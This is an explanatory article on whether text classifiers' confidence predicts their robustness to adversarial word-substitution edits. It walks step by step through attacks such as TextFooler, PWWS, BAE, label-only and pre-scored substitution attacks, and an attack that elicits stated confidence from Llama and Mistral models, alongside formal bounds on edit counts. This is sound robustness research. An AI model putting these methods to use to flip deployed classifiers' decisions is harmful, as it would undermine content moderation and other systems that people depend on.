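# Classifier confidence as a predictor of robustness to adversarial text edits

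## What do a classifier's confidence and its robustness to edits measure?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of labels, such as positive and negative for film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks that return a probability with each label, called the classifier's confidence. In an adversarial attack, someone rewords a text, changing as little as possible, to get the classifier to give it a different label. A classifier is robust if such attacks fail or need many changes. The classifier returns a confidence with every label, while measuring robustness requires running attacks on many texts, so it would be useful if confidence could predict robustness. There is some reason to expect that it can, since the probability of the original label has to fall before the label changes.

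A classifier can be highly confident in a label and still change it after a one-word edit. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on their open-source library of attacks, gives an example from a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier labelled a snippet of film review, "Perfect performance by the actor", positive with a probability of 99%. When an attack replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled it negative with a probability of 100%. The 99% therefore did not mean that only heavy rewriting could change the label, as most people would assume. The example is a showpiece, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

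### Logits, confidence and the margin

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each label, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. With logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ for $K$ labels, the probability of label $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest.

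With two labels, margin and confidence carry the same information. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the larger exponential gives, for a margin $m$ and confidence $p$,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad m = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A margin of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, 2.2 gives 0.90, 4.6 gives 0.99 and 6.9 gives 0.999. Confidence changes less and less with margin as it approaches 1, so going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about as much margin as going from 0.5 to 0.90. For the actor review, the positive logit was about 4.6 higher than the negative logit before the edit. Afterwards it was at least 5.3 lower, since that is the smallest margin at which confidence rounds to 100%. The one-word edit moved the difference between the two logits by more than nine units.

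With more than two labels, confidence and margin no longer determine each other. If the margin is $m$ and there are $K$ labels, the confidence can lie anywhere between $1/(1+(K-1)e^{-m})$ and $1/(1+e^{-m})$, depending on how the remaining labels score. With four labels and a margin of 2.2, the confidence can be as low as 0.75 or close to 0.90. Conversely, if the confidence is 0.45 among six labels, a rival label may also have 0.45, which makes the margin zero, or the other five may have 0.11 each, which makes it about 1.4.

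The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two labels tie for the highest score. On it the margin is zero, and with two labels the confidence is exactly 0.5. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes between two distances to a tie, one for the input and one for its features, the list of numbers that the network computes from the input. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, so the distance the features would have to move is the difference between the logits divided by the size of the difference between the two sets of weights. The distance the input would have to move has no such formula, and for deep networks nobody can compute it exactly in reasonable time. The margin approximates the distance in features, but an adversary has to change the input. Because the network can stretch one region of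 inputs and compress another, an input with a smaller margin may be harder to push over the boundary than one with a larger margin.

### Which edits count

For images, distance in the input has a natural meaning. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and an attacker can shift all of them by an amount too small for anyone to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never indistinguishable. Even a small change to a text can also change its meaning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) note in *Elephant in the Room* that invisible noise will not make a panda look like a gibbon to a person, while a single "not" can reverse a review. If an attacker replaces "amazing" with "awful", a good sentiment classifier should change its prediction.

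So an attack on text needs a rule for which edits it may make. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example. Its rules are typical. It replaces whole words but leaves function words such as "the" alone. Each replacement must be among the 50 nearest synonyms in a table of word vectors, with a similarity of at least 0.7, and must be the same part of speech as the original word. The edited text as a whole must also stay above a set similarity to the original, as measured by a separate language model.

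These filters let through some edits that change the meaning. When Morris and colleagues asked people whether TextFooler's edits preserved the meaning, the average answer was 3.28 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", so a classifier that switches its label to negative is arguably correct.

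Once the rule for allowed edits is set, the natural measure of a text's robustness is its minimum edit count, the smallest number of allowed edits that changes its label. For the actor review it is 1. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses this count minus one, which is the largest number of substitutions that a classifier can withstand whatever the adversary picks. The minimum is hard to find because there are so many candidate texts. A review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million versions, since each position has six options, counting the original word. Only 1,175 of those differ from the original in one or two words, so a computer can quickly check whether one or two edits suffice. Finding the minimum is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method avoids a combinatorial explosion in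 the worst case. Attacks check only some of the candidates, so the number of words that a successful attack changes is only an upper bound on the minimum edit count. A failed attack gives no upper bound.

### How much an attack costs

Most experiments can't find the minimum, so they report attack effort, which is how many words a particular attack changed to flip a label and how many queries it made. A query is one submission of a candidate text to the classifier. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews and an LSTM, a type of neural network older than BERT. The LSTM labelled 157 reviews correctly. The attack, which misspells words, skipped the 43 that were already wrong and flipped 128 of the rest. Its attack success rate is 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all 200 reviews still labelled correctly afterwards,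 which is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. This measure includes the original mistakes, so a classifier that makes many of them will have a low accuracy under attack however hard its correct answers are to flip. On average the attack changed 15.5% of the words, about three in a review of this length, and made 32.7 queries.

BERT, the newer network, did no better against a different attack. In tests by Jin and colleagues, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, changing 16.7% of the words and using 166 queries on average. On news items, it cut accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5%, changing 22.0% of the words and using 357 queries.

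Some researchers measure an edit by how much it changes the text's meaning instead of how many words it changes. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, define a text's minimum perturbation size as the smallest semantic distance, measured between sentence vectors, at which an allowed edit flips the label. They class a text as attackable when that distance falls below a strict limit. The two measures can disagree, since one badly chosen synonym may change the meaning more than three good ones.

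All of these numbers depend heavily on which edits are allowed. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search, tightened its similarity thresholds until people agreed that the edits preserved meaning, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining successful edits were tiny. For example, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label.

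Four datasets recur in this research, all of them collections of short texts.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (Stanford Sentiment Treebank) | Film reviews | Positive, negative (a five-grade version also exists) | 6,920 for training, 872 for validation, about 1,820 for testing |
| Rotten Tomatoes (also "MR") | Single sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 5,331 of each |
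| Twitter Emotions | Tweets | Sadness, love, anger, surprise, joy, fear | 16,000 for training, 2,000 for validation, 2,000 for testing |
| AG News | Titles and descriptions of news articles | World, sports, business, science and technology | 120,000 for training, 7,600 for testing |

### Calibration

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) call a classifier calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are correct. To measure miscalibration, they group predictions into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by its number of predictions. For a network trained on the two-label SST, this average was 6.63%. It fell to 1.84% after they divided all logits by a single well-chosen number, the temperature, which changes the confidence without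 changing any predicted label. Not all later networks are as poorly calibrated. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that in some recent model families, calibration worsens only slowly as the test data drift away from the training data.

Calibration, however, describes how often a classifier is right on ordinary texts. An adversary starts from one text and searches its possible rewrites for one that the classifier gets wrong, so accuracy on ordinary texts no longer applies. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on Rotten Tomatoes from DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Its average confidence was 97.08% and its accuracy 88.96%, making it about eight points overconfident. Under attack by TextFooler, its accuracy was 17.82%. A better temperature could close the eight-point gap, but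 the same substitutions would still flip the classifier's labels.

A classifier can have low confidence and still be robust to edits. For example, a program that ignores its input and always returns positive with a probability just above 0.5 would have nearly the lowest possible confidence, but no edit could change its prediction. It would also be almost perfectly calibrated on Rotten Tomatoes, where half the sentences are positive.

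A classifier can keep its label under most random word substitutions even when a search can find substitutions that change it. On IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, Yang and colleagues flipped BERT's label on more than 89.7% of the texts by changing 4.5 words on average. When they picked the substitutions at random, the label held with a probability above 0.9 for more than 90% of the reviews.

### Three claims about confidence and robustness

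The idea that confidence indicates robustness combines three claims. Any one of them can be true while the others are false, so the following sections test them separately.

One claim is that, within a single model, confident texts need more edits than unconfident ones. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) gives some recent support from six language models answering questions on French texts. Small edits that were not designed to cause errors turned right answers wrong most often in the quarter of cases with the narrowest gap between the top two probabilities. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) suggests a limit. It trained 180 small classifiers on SST, AG News, Twitter Emotions and two other datasets, then varied how the classifiers ran while keeping each text the same. Changes in numerical rounding flipped labels only where the top two labels nearly tied. But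 when a change in padding, the blank filler that brings texts to equal length, shifted the position number attached to each word, labels flipped across a wide range of confidence. Swapping a word is closer to the padding case because it also changes what the network receives, although it affects one word rather than all of them.

A separate claim is that, of two classifiers, the more confident one is more robust. With two labels, multiplying every logit by ten raises a model's confidence on every text but doesn't make the model more robust, because the same edits still flip the same labels. The texts also stay in the same order from least to most confident, so any link between confidence and robustness across the model's texts is unchanged. Raina and colleagues found that highly overconfident models look more robust in standard tests, and traced much of the apparent gain to the way attacks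 search.

The last claim is that low confidence can reveal that a text has been altered. If an adversary stops editing as soon as the label flips, the altered text may lie just across the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. In the experiment on Rotten Tomatoes, average confidence fell from 97.08% on the original sentences to 86.04% on the altered ones. The difference is real, but 86% is still too high to arouse much suspicion, and the "spotless" review scored 100%. *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title for classifiers attacked through instructions planted in the text.

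## How do word-substitution attacks use confidence to flip a label?

In most word-substitution attacks, the attacker uses the classifier's confidence to tell whether an edit has helped before the label changes. If a substitution lowers the probability of the current label from 0.97 to 0.74, for example, the attacker keeps it and looks for another. The attacker needs only the probabilities the classifier returns, not knowledge of its inner workings. The best-known attacks of this kind date from 2019 and 2020, and researchers still compare new ones against them.

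### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues built, first finds out which words matter most to the prediction. It deletes each word in turn, submits the shortened text and records how far the probability of the original label falls. For a text $X$ with label $Y$, the importance of a word $w$ is

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w)$$

where $F_Y$ is the probability of $Y$ and $X \setminus w$ is the text without the word. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the score. It then sorts the words by importance and works down the list as follows.

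1. It puts each synonym that passes its filters on part of speech and meaning into the text, and submits these versions to the classifier.
2. If none of them changes the label, it keeps the one with the lowest probability for the original label, as long as that is lower than before, and goes on to the next word.
3. If one or more of them change the label, it picks the one closest in meaning to the original text and stops.

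The attack fails if the list runs out before the label changes. TextFooler never returns to a word it has already dealt with.

A sentiment classifier might label the review "A warm and clever film with a great cast" positive with a probability of 0.97 (all numbers here are invented). Deleting "clever" lowers the probability to 0.88, deleting "great" to 0.91 and deleting "warm" to 0.94, while deleting any other word barely changes it. TextFooler therefore starts with "clever". Of the synonyms that pass its filters, "smart" gives 0.96, "crafty" 0.85 and "cunning" 0.74, so it keeps "cunning". For "great" it tries "terrific" (0.75), "grand" (0.67) and "huge" (0.58), and keeps "huge". For "warm" it tries "balmy" (0.55), "toasty" (0.44) and "lukewarm" (0.31), and either of the last two flips the label to negative.

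| Step | Text | Probability of positive | Positive logit minus negative logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A warm and clever film with a great cast | 0.97 | 3.5 |
| First swap | A warm and **cunning** film with a great cast | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Second swap | A warm and **cunning** film with a **huge** cast | 0.58 | 0.3 |
| Third swap | A **toasty** and **cunning** film with a **huge** cast | 0.44 | −0.2 |

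Both "toasty" and "lukewarm" flip the label. TextFooler picks "toasty" because it changes the meaning of the sentence less, even though "lukewarm" lowers the probability further. The attack has changed three of nine words and used 19 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and nine for the synonyms.

If each swap lowers the logit difference by the same amount regardless of the other swaps, "cunning" and "lukewarm" alone would lower the probability to 0.48, flipping the label with two changes instead of three. TextFooler misses this pair because it processes "great" before "warm".

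### What PWWS and BAE do differently

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, described an attack called PWWS that plans all its swaps in advance. For every word it finds the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and records that drop, $\Delta P_i$. It also records the word's saliency, $S_i$, which is the drop when a placeholder for an unknown word takes its place. PWWS then makes the swaps in order of

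$$H_i = \mathrm{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

until the label changes. A word comes early if the prediction depends on it and if a damaging substitute exists, whereas TextFooler's ranking takes no account of the substitutes. In the invented review, with the deletion drops standing in for saliency, PWWS would swap in "cunning" and then "lukewarm", and so flip the label with two changes.

PWWS needs many queries because it tests the substitutes for every word before it changes any. In *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025) ran PWWS and TextFooler against BERT on IMDb reviews. PWWS changed 7.35% of the words and used 1,439 queries on average, while TextFooler changed 14.06% and used 107. Query counts can only be compared within one experiment. In Jin and colleagues' own test against BERT on IMDb, TextFooler used 1,134 queries on average, more than ten times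 the figure from Enhos and colleagues.

BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) uses confidence almost exactly as TextFooler does. It ranks words by how much deleting each one lowers the probability of the correct label, keeps the change that lowers that probability most, and stops at the first flip. Unlike TextFooler, it finds new words by blanking out a word and using BERT's original language model, which predicts missing words, to fill the gap with something that suits the context. It can also insert a word next to an existing one. Since "bad" fits the gap in "the food was good" as well as "good" does, BAE discards candidates that change the sentence's meaning too much.

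Attacks that use confidence in the same way can lower accuracy by very different amounts, depending on which edits they allow. In Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests on short film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 85.28% before attack. It fell to 44.05% when BAE could only replace words, to 30.74% under TextFooler, and to 19.21% when BAE could both replace a word and insert another beside it.

### Where the attack stops

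These attacks stop at the first flip, so how far the altered text ends up past the decision boundary depends on the last swap. Two news items that Ren and colleagues attacked with PWWS show how much this varies. Replacing "publishing" with "publication" changed one item's label from business to science and technology, with a confidence of only 33.81%. The lowest possible confidence with four labels is 25%, so the classifier was close to a tie. Replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" changed the other item's label from science to world news with a confidence of 86.66%, higher than the classifier's 74.25% confidence in the original label.

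Meng and Wattenhofer (2020), in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, recorded the probability of the original label after each swap for several texts. Their attack uses the internals of the classifier, an LSTM, to measure how far the text's features are from the decision boundary, and picks the synonym that moves them furthest towards it. One negative review of a dinosaur film started at 84.19%, and three swaps lowered the probability to 76.55%, 62.62% and finally 42.93%. A positive review started at 96.37%. Changing "great" to "smashing" brought it to 50.12%, and a second swap flipped the label. A third review, classified as negative with 99.42% probability, flipped when "tedious" became "wordy".

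The review that the classifier labeled most confidently needed the fewest word swaps of the three. Meng and Wattenhofer chose these reviews as examples, so the reviews show that this can happen but not how often.

Their figures also show that, with two labels, guiding the attack by distance is nearly the same as guiding it by confidence. For the first two reviews, the difference between the logits is about 2.1 times the recorded distance at every step where rounding allows a comparison. The synonym that moves the features furthest towards the boundary therefore also lowers confidence the most.

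### How much the probabilities help

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with an attack that swaps in random synonyms until the label changes. Their tests predate attacks on BERT and used older neural networks. Against a convolutional network on IMDb, random swaps cut accuracy from 86.55% to 45.36% and replaced 22.01% of the words. PWWS cut accuracy to 5.50% and replaced 3.81% of the words, or about 12 words instead of 72 in a review of average length.

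An attack that replaced words in their original order but chose each synonym by the drop in probability cut accuracy to 10.00% and replaced 15.06% of the words. Choosing synonyms by probability therefore accounted for most of the extra flips, and attacking the words in a better order accounted for most of the reduction in words replaced. PWWS had a smaller advantage over random swaps on AG News, where random swaps cut the same type of network's accuracy from 90.56% to 74.13% while replacing 22.22% of the words, and PWWS cut it to 56.72% while replacing 16.76%.

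Confidence guides the attacker's search and may also serve as a warning sign for the defender, which complicates any test of whether it predicts robustness. The number of words TextFooler changes depends both on how many edits the text can withstand and on how well the probabilities guide the search. If TextFooler changes more words in confident texts, those texts may really need more edits, or TextFooler may have found a worse route because the probabilities gave it little information. For instance, confidence rounds to 1.000 at a logit margin of either 12 or 9, so an attacker who sees three decimals cannot tell that a swap that lowers the margin from 12 to 9 has covered a quarter of the distance to a label flip. This is one way an overconfident model can look more robust than it is.

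### Attacks that see only the label

The owner of a classifier can withhold the probabilities and return only the label. *TextDecepter* (2020), which proposes an attack for this case, points out that the probabilities are easy to hide and that the important words are hard to find without them. Deleting a word usually doesn't change the label, so all words look equally unimportant.

Attacks that see only labels, not confidence scores, start from a text already on the other side of the decision boundary. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, replace randomly chosen words with random synonyms until the label flips or 30% of the words have changed. If the label flips, they put original words back one at a time, beginning with those that restore the most meaning, for as long as the new label holds. This moves the text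 back towards the boundary. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best versions so far, then looks for wording still closer to the original. The search needs many queries because each query reveals only which side of the boundary a text is on.

In *TextHoaxer* (2022), Ye, Miao and colleagues limited such attacks to 1,000 queries per text. The random start alone cut BERT's accuracy to 1.0% on short film reviews and 2.8% on AG News. It doesn't check whether the whole sentence keeps its meaning, which makes flipping the label easier. The attacks differed in how many of the original words they could then restore. On the film reviews, TextHoaxer ended with 11.9% of the words changed, Maheshwary and colleagues' attack with 14.5%, and a version of TextFooler that saw only labels with 16.3%.

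In Jin and colleagues' test on the same dataset, the original TextFooler had access to the probabilities and still changed 16.7% of the words, but it used only 166 queries on average. So hiding the probabilities raised the number of queries much more than the number of words changed. The comparison is rough because the two experiments set different limits on how much the edits could change the meaning.

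Label-only attacks are better suited to testing whether confidence predicts robustness because their search doesn't use the classifier's confidence in the original text. Any correlation between that confidence and the number of words changed therefore cannot come from the attacker's use of probabilities. *Q-FAKER* (2025) studies an even more restricted attacker, who sees neither probabilities nor labels and submits a single altered sentence, so there is no search for confidence to guide.

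### Flips that take one word

Many successful attacks change only one word. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) reports how often this happened when TextFooler, BAE and CLARE attacked BERT. CLARE, like BAE, takes its substitutes from a language model. The last column is the product of the two before it, and shows the share of all correctly classified texts that the attack flipped with one word.

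| Dataset | Attack | Texts flipped | Flips that changed one word | Texts flipped with one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 11% |
| AG News | BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 7% |
| AG News | CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 33% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 36% |
| Film reviews | BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | 28% |
| Film reviews | CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 60% |

Some words worked again and again. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly turned business news into technology news. Xu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call $\kappa$. For a given word, $\kappa$ is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label flips when that word replaces one of the sentence's words at some position. Their second measure, $\rho$, describes the whole classifier. It is the share of all pairs of a sentence and a vocabulary word for which no position gives a flip,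 so it equals one minus the average $\kappa$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w \in V}\kappa(w)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. Neither measure requires the edited sentence to be fluent or to keep its meaning. For BERT, $\rho$ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on the film reviews, so most pairs left the label alone. But words in the most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 38.7% of the news items and 49.4% of the reviews.

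Xu and colleagues built an attack that tries the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$ at every position and changes only one word. It applies similarity limits and takes fluency into account. Against BERT it flipped 82.7% of the news items and 93.5% of the reviews. Human judges thought that 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews still deserved their original label. Under these rules the minimum edit count is 1 for the great majority of texts, so there is little variation for confidence to predict. There is more when the rules are strict enough that some texts need one edit and others five.

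Xu and colleagues use the probability of the correct label to find flips faster. They estimate how much each substitution would lower that probability and try those with the largest estimated drop first. $\kappa$ and $\rho$ count only the flips, with $\kappa$ averaging over sentences and $\rho$ over sentences and words, so neither can show whether confident sentences are harder to flip. The same data could also be used to score each sentence by the share of the vocabulary that can flip it. Comparing that score with the sentence's confidence would test the link directly.

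### Asking a language model how sure it is

Many people now classify texts by asking a large language model for a label, and commercial services often return only the model's written answer. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, showed that an attacker can get a usable confidence score by asking the model for one. They prompted the model for several guesses at the label (20 for sentiment and news topics), then asked it to rate each guess on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest". Each guess adds points to its label, with more for higher ratings, and a label's share of the total serves as its probability.

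The attack then works much like TextFooler, except that it picks up to five words per text at random instead of ranking them. It keeps a synonym if the stated confidence falls. Formento and colleagues tested it on two open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared it with TextHoaxer and SSPAttack, another label-only attack. They used SST, AG News and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The table gives the share of correct answers that each attack turned into wrong ones.

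| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | SSPAttack | TextHoaxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST | 19.7% | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG News | 30.7% | 26.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 45.7% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SST | 17.9% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 38.3% | 20.0% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 39.3% | 31.0% | 26.2% |

The attack also used fewer queries. A successful flip on SST with Llama-3-8B took 26 queries on average, compared with 83 for SSPAttack and 171 for TextHoaxer. An attack with no feedback never succeeded more than 3.6% of the time on any dataset. Success rates against the language models are well below those against BERT, but the limits on editing differ, so the gap does not show that the language models are more robust. Both language models are small by 2026 standards.

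The stated confidence did not have to be accurate to help the attacker. Formento and colleagues call Llama-3-8B well calibrated, but its stated confidence on SST differed from its accuracy by 12.6 points on average, a larger gap than the 6.63 points Guo and colleagues found for an uncorrected network on the same dataset. An attacker only needs the score to fall as the text gets closer to the decision boundary, so a model that always overstated its confidence by the same amount would guide the search as well as an accurate one.

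In one case, Formento and colleagues let the search continue after the label flipped. The model's score for "negative" on a favourable film review rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after one swap. The second swap flipped the label at 0.78, and further swaps raised the score to 0.94 and then 0.97. An attacker who changes more words than the flip requires can therefore produce a text that the model misclassifies with high confidence.

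### Finding the swaps in advance

The attack by Enhos and colleagues, from December 2025, scores word substitutions before it is given a text to attack. A modified TextFooler first attacks film reviews and records which substitutions change the label. A substitution's score rises with the drop in confidence it causes and with how often it has succeeded, and falls with the amount of meaning it loses. To attack a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring substitutions until the label flips, then undoes any that were unnecessary. According to Enhos and colleagues, applying and undoing the substitutions requires only the classifier's label.

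Against BERT on IMDb, the attack succeeded on 99.70% of the reviews with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30% fewer than the tested attack with the next-lowest average. The query count excludes preparation, which was estimated to take under an hour on one high-end graphics processor. Human readers gave about 96 of 100 altered texts their original label, but often called the wording clunky or unnatural.

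The attack worked nearly as well when Enhos and colleagues prepared the substitutions on a similar model instead of the target, with 99.29% success and 30.01 queries. An attacker with access to a similar model therefore doesn't need the target's probabilities. The two models have to be fairly alike, however, because the most effective substitutes for a given word differed between BERT and two older kinds of network.

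## Why can two equally confident texts need different numbers of edits?

The number of edits needed to flip a prediction depends on the margin divided by how much each edit reduces it, and confidence measures only the margin. Suppose a classifier gives two reviews a margin of 2.2. If one swap can reduce the first review's margin by 2.5, a single edit may flip the prediction. If no swap can reduce the second review's margin by more than 0.5, flipping it takes at least five edits.

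### The bound and its proof

Let $m(x)$ be the margin of a text $x$, and let $D$ be the most that one allowed edit can shrink the gap between the logit of the chosen label and the logit of any rival. The minimum edit count $N(x)$ then satisfies

$$N(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{D}$$

To prove this, let $y$ be the chosen label and $j$ any rival. The gap $z_y - z_j$ starts at $m(x)$ or more, because the margin is the gap to the closest rival. Each edit shrinks the gap by at most $D$, so after $k$ edits it is still at least $m(x) - kD$. If $k$ is below $m(x)/D$, the gap is positive for every rival, and $y$ keeps the highest logit. Changing the label therefore takes at least $m(x)/D$ edits, rounded up to a whole number.

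*Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (Khazem, 2026) gives essentially this proof for images, with distance in place of the number of edits. That version requires the limit on sensitivity to hold only within some radius of the input, so the guarantee stops at that radius. Similarly, if a value of $D$ holds for all versions of a text within three edits of the original, it supports claims about three edits but not about ten.

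### Three texts in a linear model

A simple sentiment classifier gives each word one weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. The sum is the positive logit minus the negative logit, so the label is positive when the sum is above zero. The three reviews below use invented weights, and words not listed have a weight of zero.

- Text A is "A superb thriller with a slow start". "Superb" has a weight of 3.0 and "slow" has −0.8. The synonym "superlative" has a weight of only 0.5.
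- Text B is "A warm, witty, tender, clever and lively film". "Warm" and "witty" have 0.5 each, and the other three adjectives have 0.4 each. Every adjective has one synonym, whose weight is 0.5 lower.
- Text C is "A flawless film with a good cast". "Flawless" has 4.0 and "good" has 0.6. The synonym "faultless" has −1.0, perhaps because the model met it mostly in bad reviews.

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
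|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Largest drop from one swap | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Margin divided by largest drop | 0.88 | 4.4 | 0.92 |
| Minimum edit count | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Replacing "superb" lowers text A's margin to −0.3 and flips the classifier's prediction. Text B still has a margin of 0.2 after four swaps, and the fifth lowers it to −0.3. Text C has the highest confidence of the three, but a single swap lowers its margin from 4.6 to −0.4, so it is less robust than text B.

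For a linear model, a computer can quickly find the exact minimum number of edits. It finds the largest drop at each position, then adds these drops from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds the margin. The bound uses only the single largest drop, so it can be lower than the true count even for a linear model. If a text has a margin of 2.2, one drop of 2.0 and many drops of 0.1, the bound is two edits, but the label flips only after four.

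### Edits that interact

In a neural network, the effect of replacing a word depends on the other words in the text. For example, a network might label the review "Funny and moving" positive with a margin of 2.2. Replacing either adjective alone lowers the margin by only 0.3 because the other still supports the label, but replacing both lowers it by 3.0 and flips the label.

Two edits are enough to flip the review, but testing only single swaps on the original would give a $D$ of 0.3 and a minimum of eight edits. The second swap takes off 2.7, and $D$ has to cover that step as well, which lowers the bound to one edit. $D$ must therefore hold for every altered version along the way. For the review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each, finding $D$ by brute force means comparing about 1.5 billion pairs of versions that differ in one word. Scoring all 60 million versions would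 already give the minimum edit count, so the bound saves work only if $D$ can be found with less computation.

Interaction also weakens greedy searches such as TextFooler, which take the best step available at each point. Deleting "funny" barely changes the probability, so TextFooler would rank it low and edit other words first. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) showed that a greedy search with a fixed number of edits reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score for its target label if the score is submodular, meaning that a swap never has more effect after other swaps than before them. They proved this property for two kinds of network, both far simpler than BERT, but the "funny and moving" review violates it.

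Yang and colleagues measured how many unnecessary edits a greedy search such as TextFooler can make. Their attack keeps several of the most promising altered texts at each step instead of one, and looks ahead before choosing the next word. They gave both attacks the same five synonyms per word and the same limit of 25% of words changed. Against BERT on 1,000 long film reviews, TextFooler flipped 71.4% and changed 8.47% of the words on average, while the broader search flipped about 90% and changed 2.87%. On short reviews, the broader search flipped 621 of 956 texts and TextFooler only 323, so at least 298 reviews that TextFooler failed to flip could be flipped under the same limits. An edit count from TextFooler can therefore make a text look much more robust than it is.

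To get a lower limit, Yang and colleagues tried every combination of up to four swaps on a sample of 200 texts from each dataset. The table shows the share of reviews on which no combination changed BERT's label. They stopped at three swaps for the long reviews, where proving one review safe already took nearly two hours on average.

| Swaps allowed | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
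| 1 | 80.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 32.5% | not tested |

Under these rules, one swap is enough to flip the classifier's label for 20% of the short reviews. Another 20% need two swaps, 16.5% need three and 11% need four. The remaining third need at least five or cannot be flipped.

### The Lipschitz constant

Mathematicians call the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input a Lipschitz constant, after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), a German mathematician. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

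$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where $d$ is the distance between the inputs. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a known constant, the definition works for any kind of input that has a proper distance. For texts, the distance can be the number of changed words, and $D$ is then the Lipschitz constant of the gap between two logits. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a survey of the subject, recommend the Levenshtein distance, which counts the characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

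Most of the theory instead measures distance between vectors. For straight-line distance, Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed safe distance as $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$, where $L$ limits how far the logit vector can move per unit of input distance. The $\sqrt{2}$ covers the worst case, in which the chosen label's logit falls while a rival's rises by the same amount. A classifier represents each word by a vector, and some synonyms have vectors much further apart than others. For word swaps, $D$ is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ times the largest distance between a word's vector and that of an allowed synonym.

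A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. This product is easy to compute but usually far too high. It is exact only if each layer stretches its input most in the direction in which the previous layer stretched it most. Twelve layers that can each double a distance give a product of 4,096, even if the network never magnifies a real edit more than tenfold. BERT has no finite product, because its attention mechanism, which lets each word's representation draw on the others, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible vectors. Texts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary do have a largest possible change per swap, because their number is finite, but there are too many to check.

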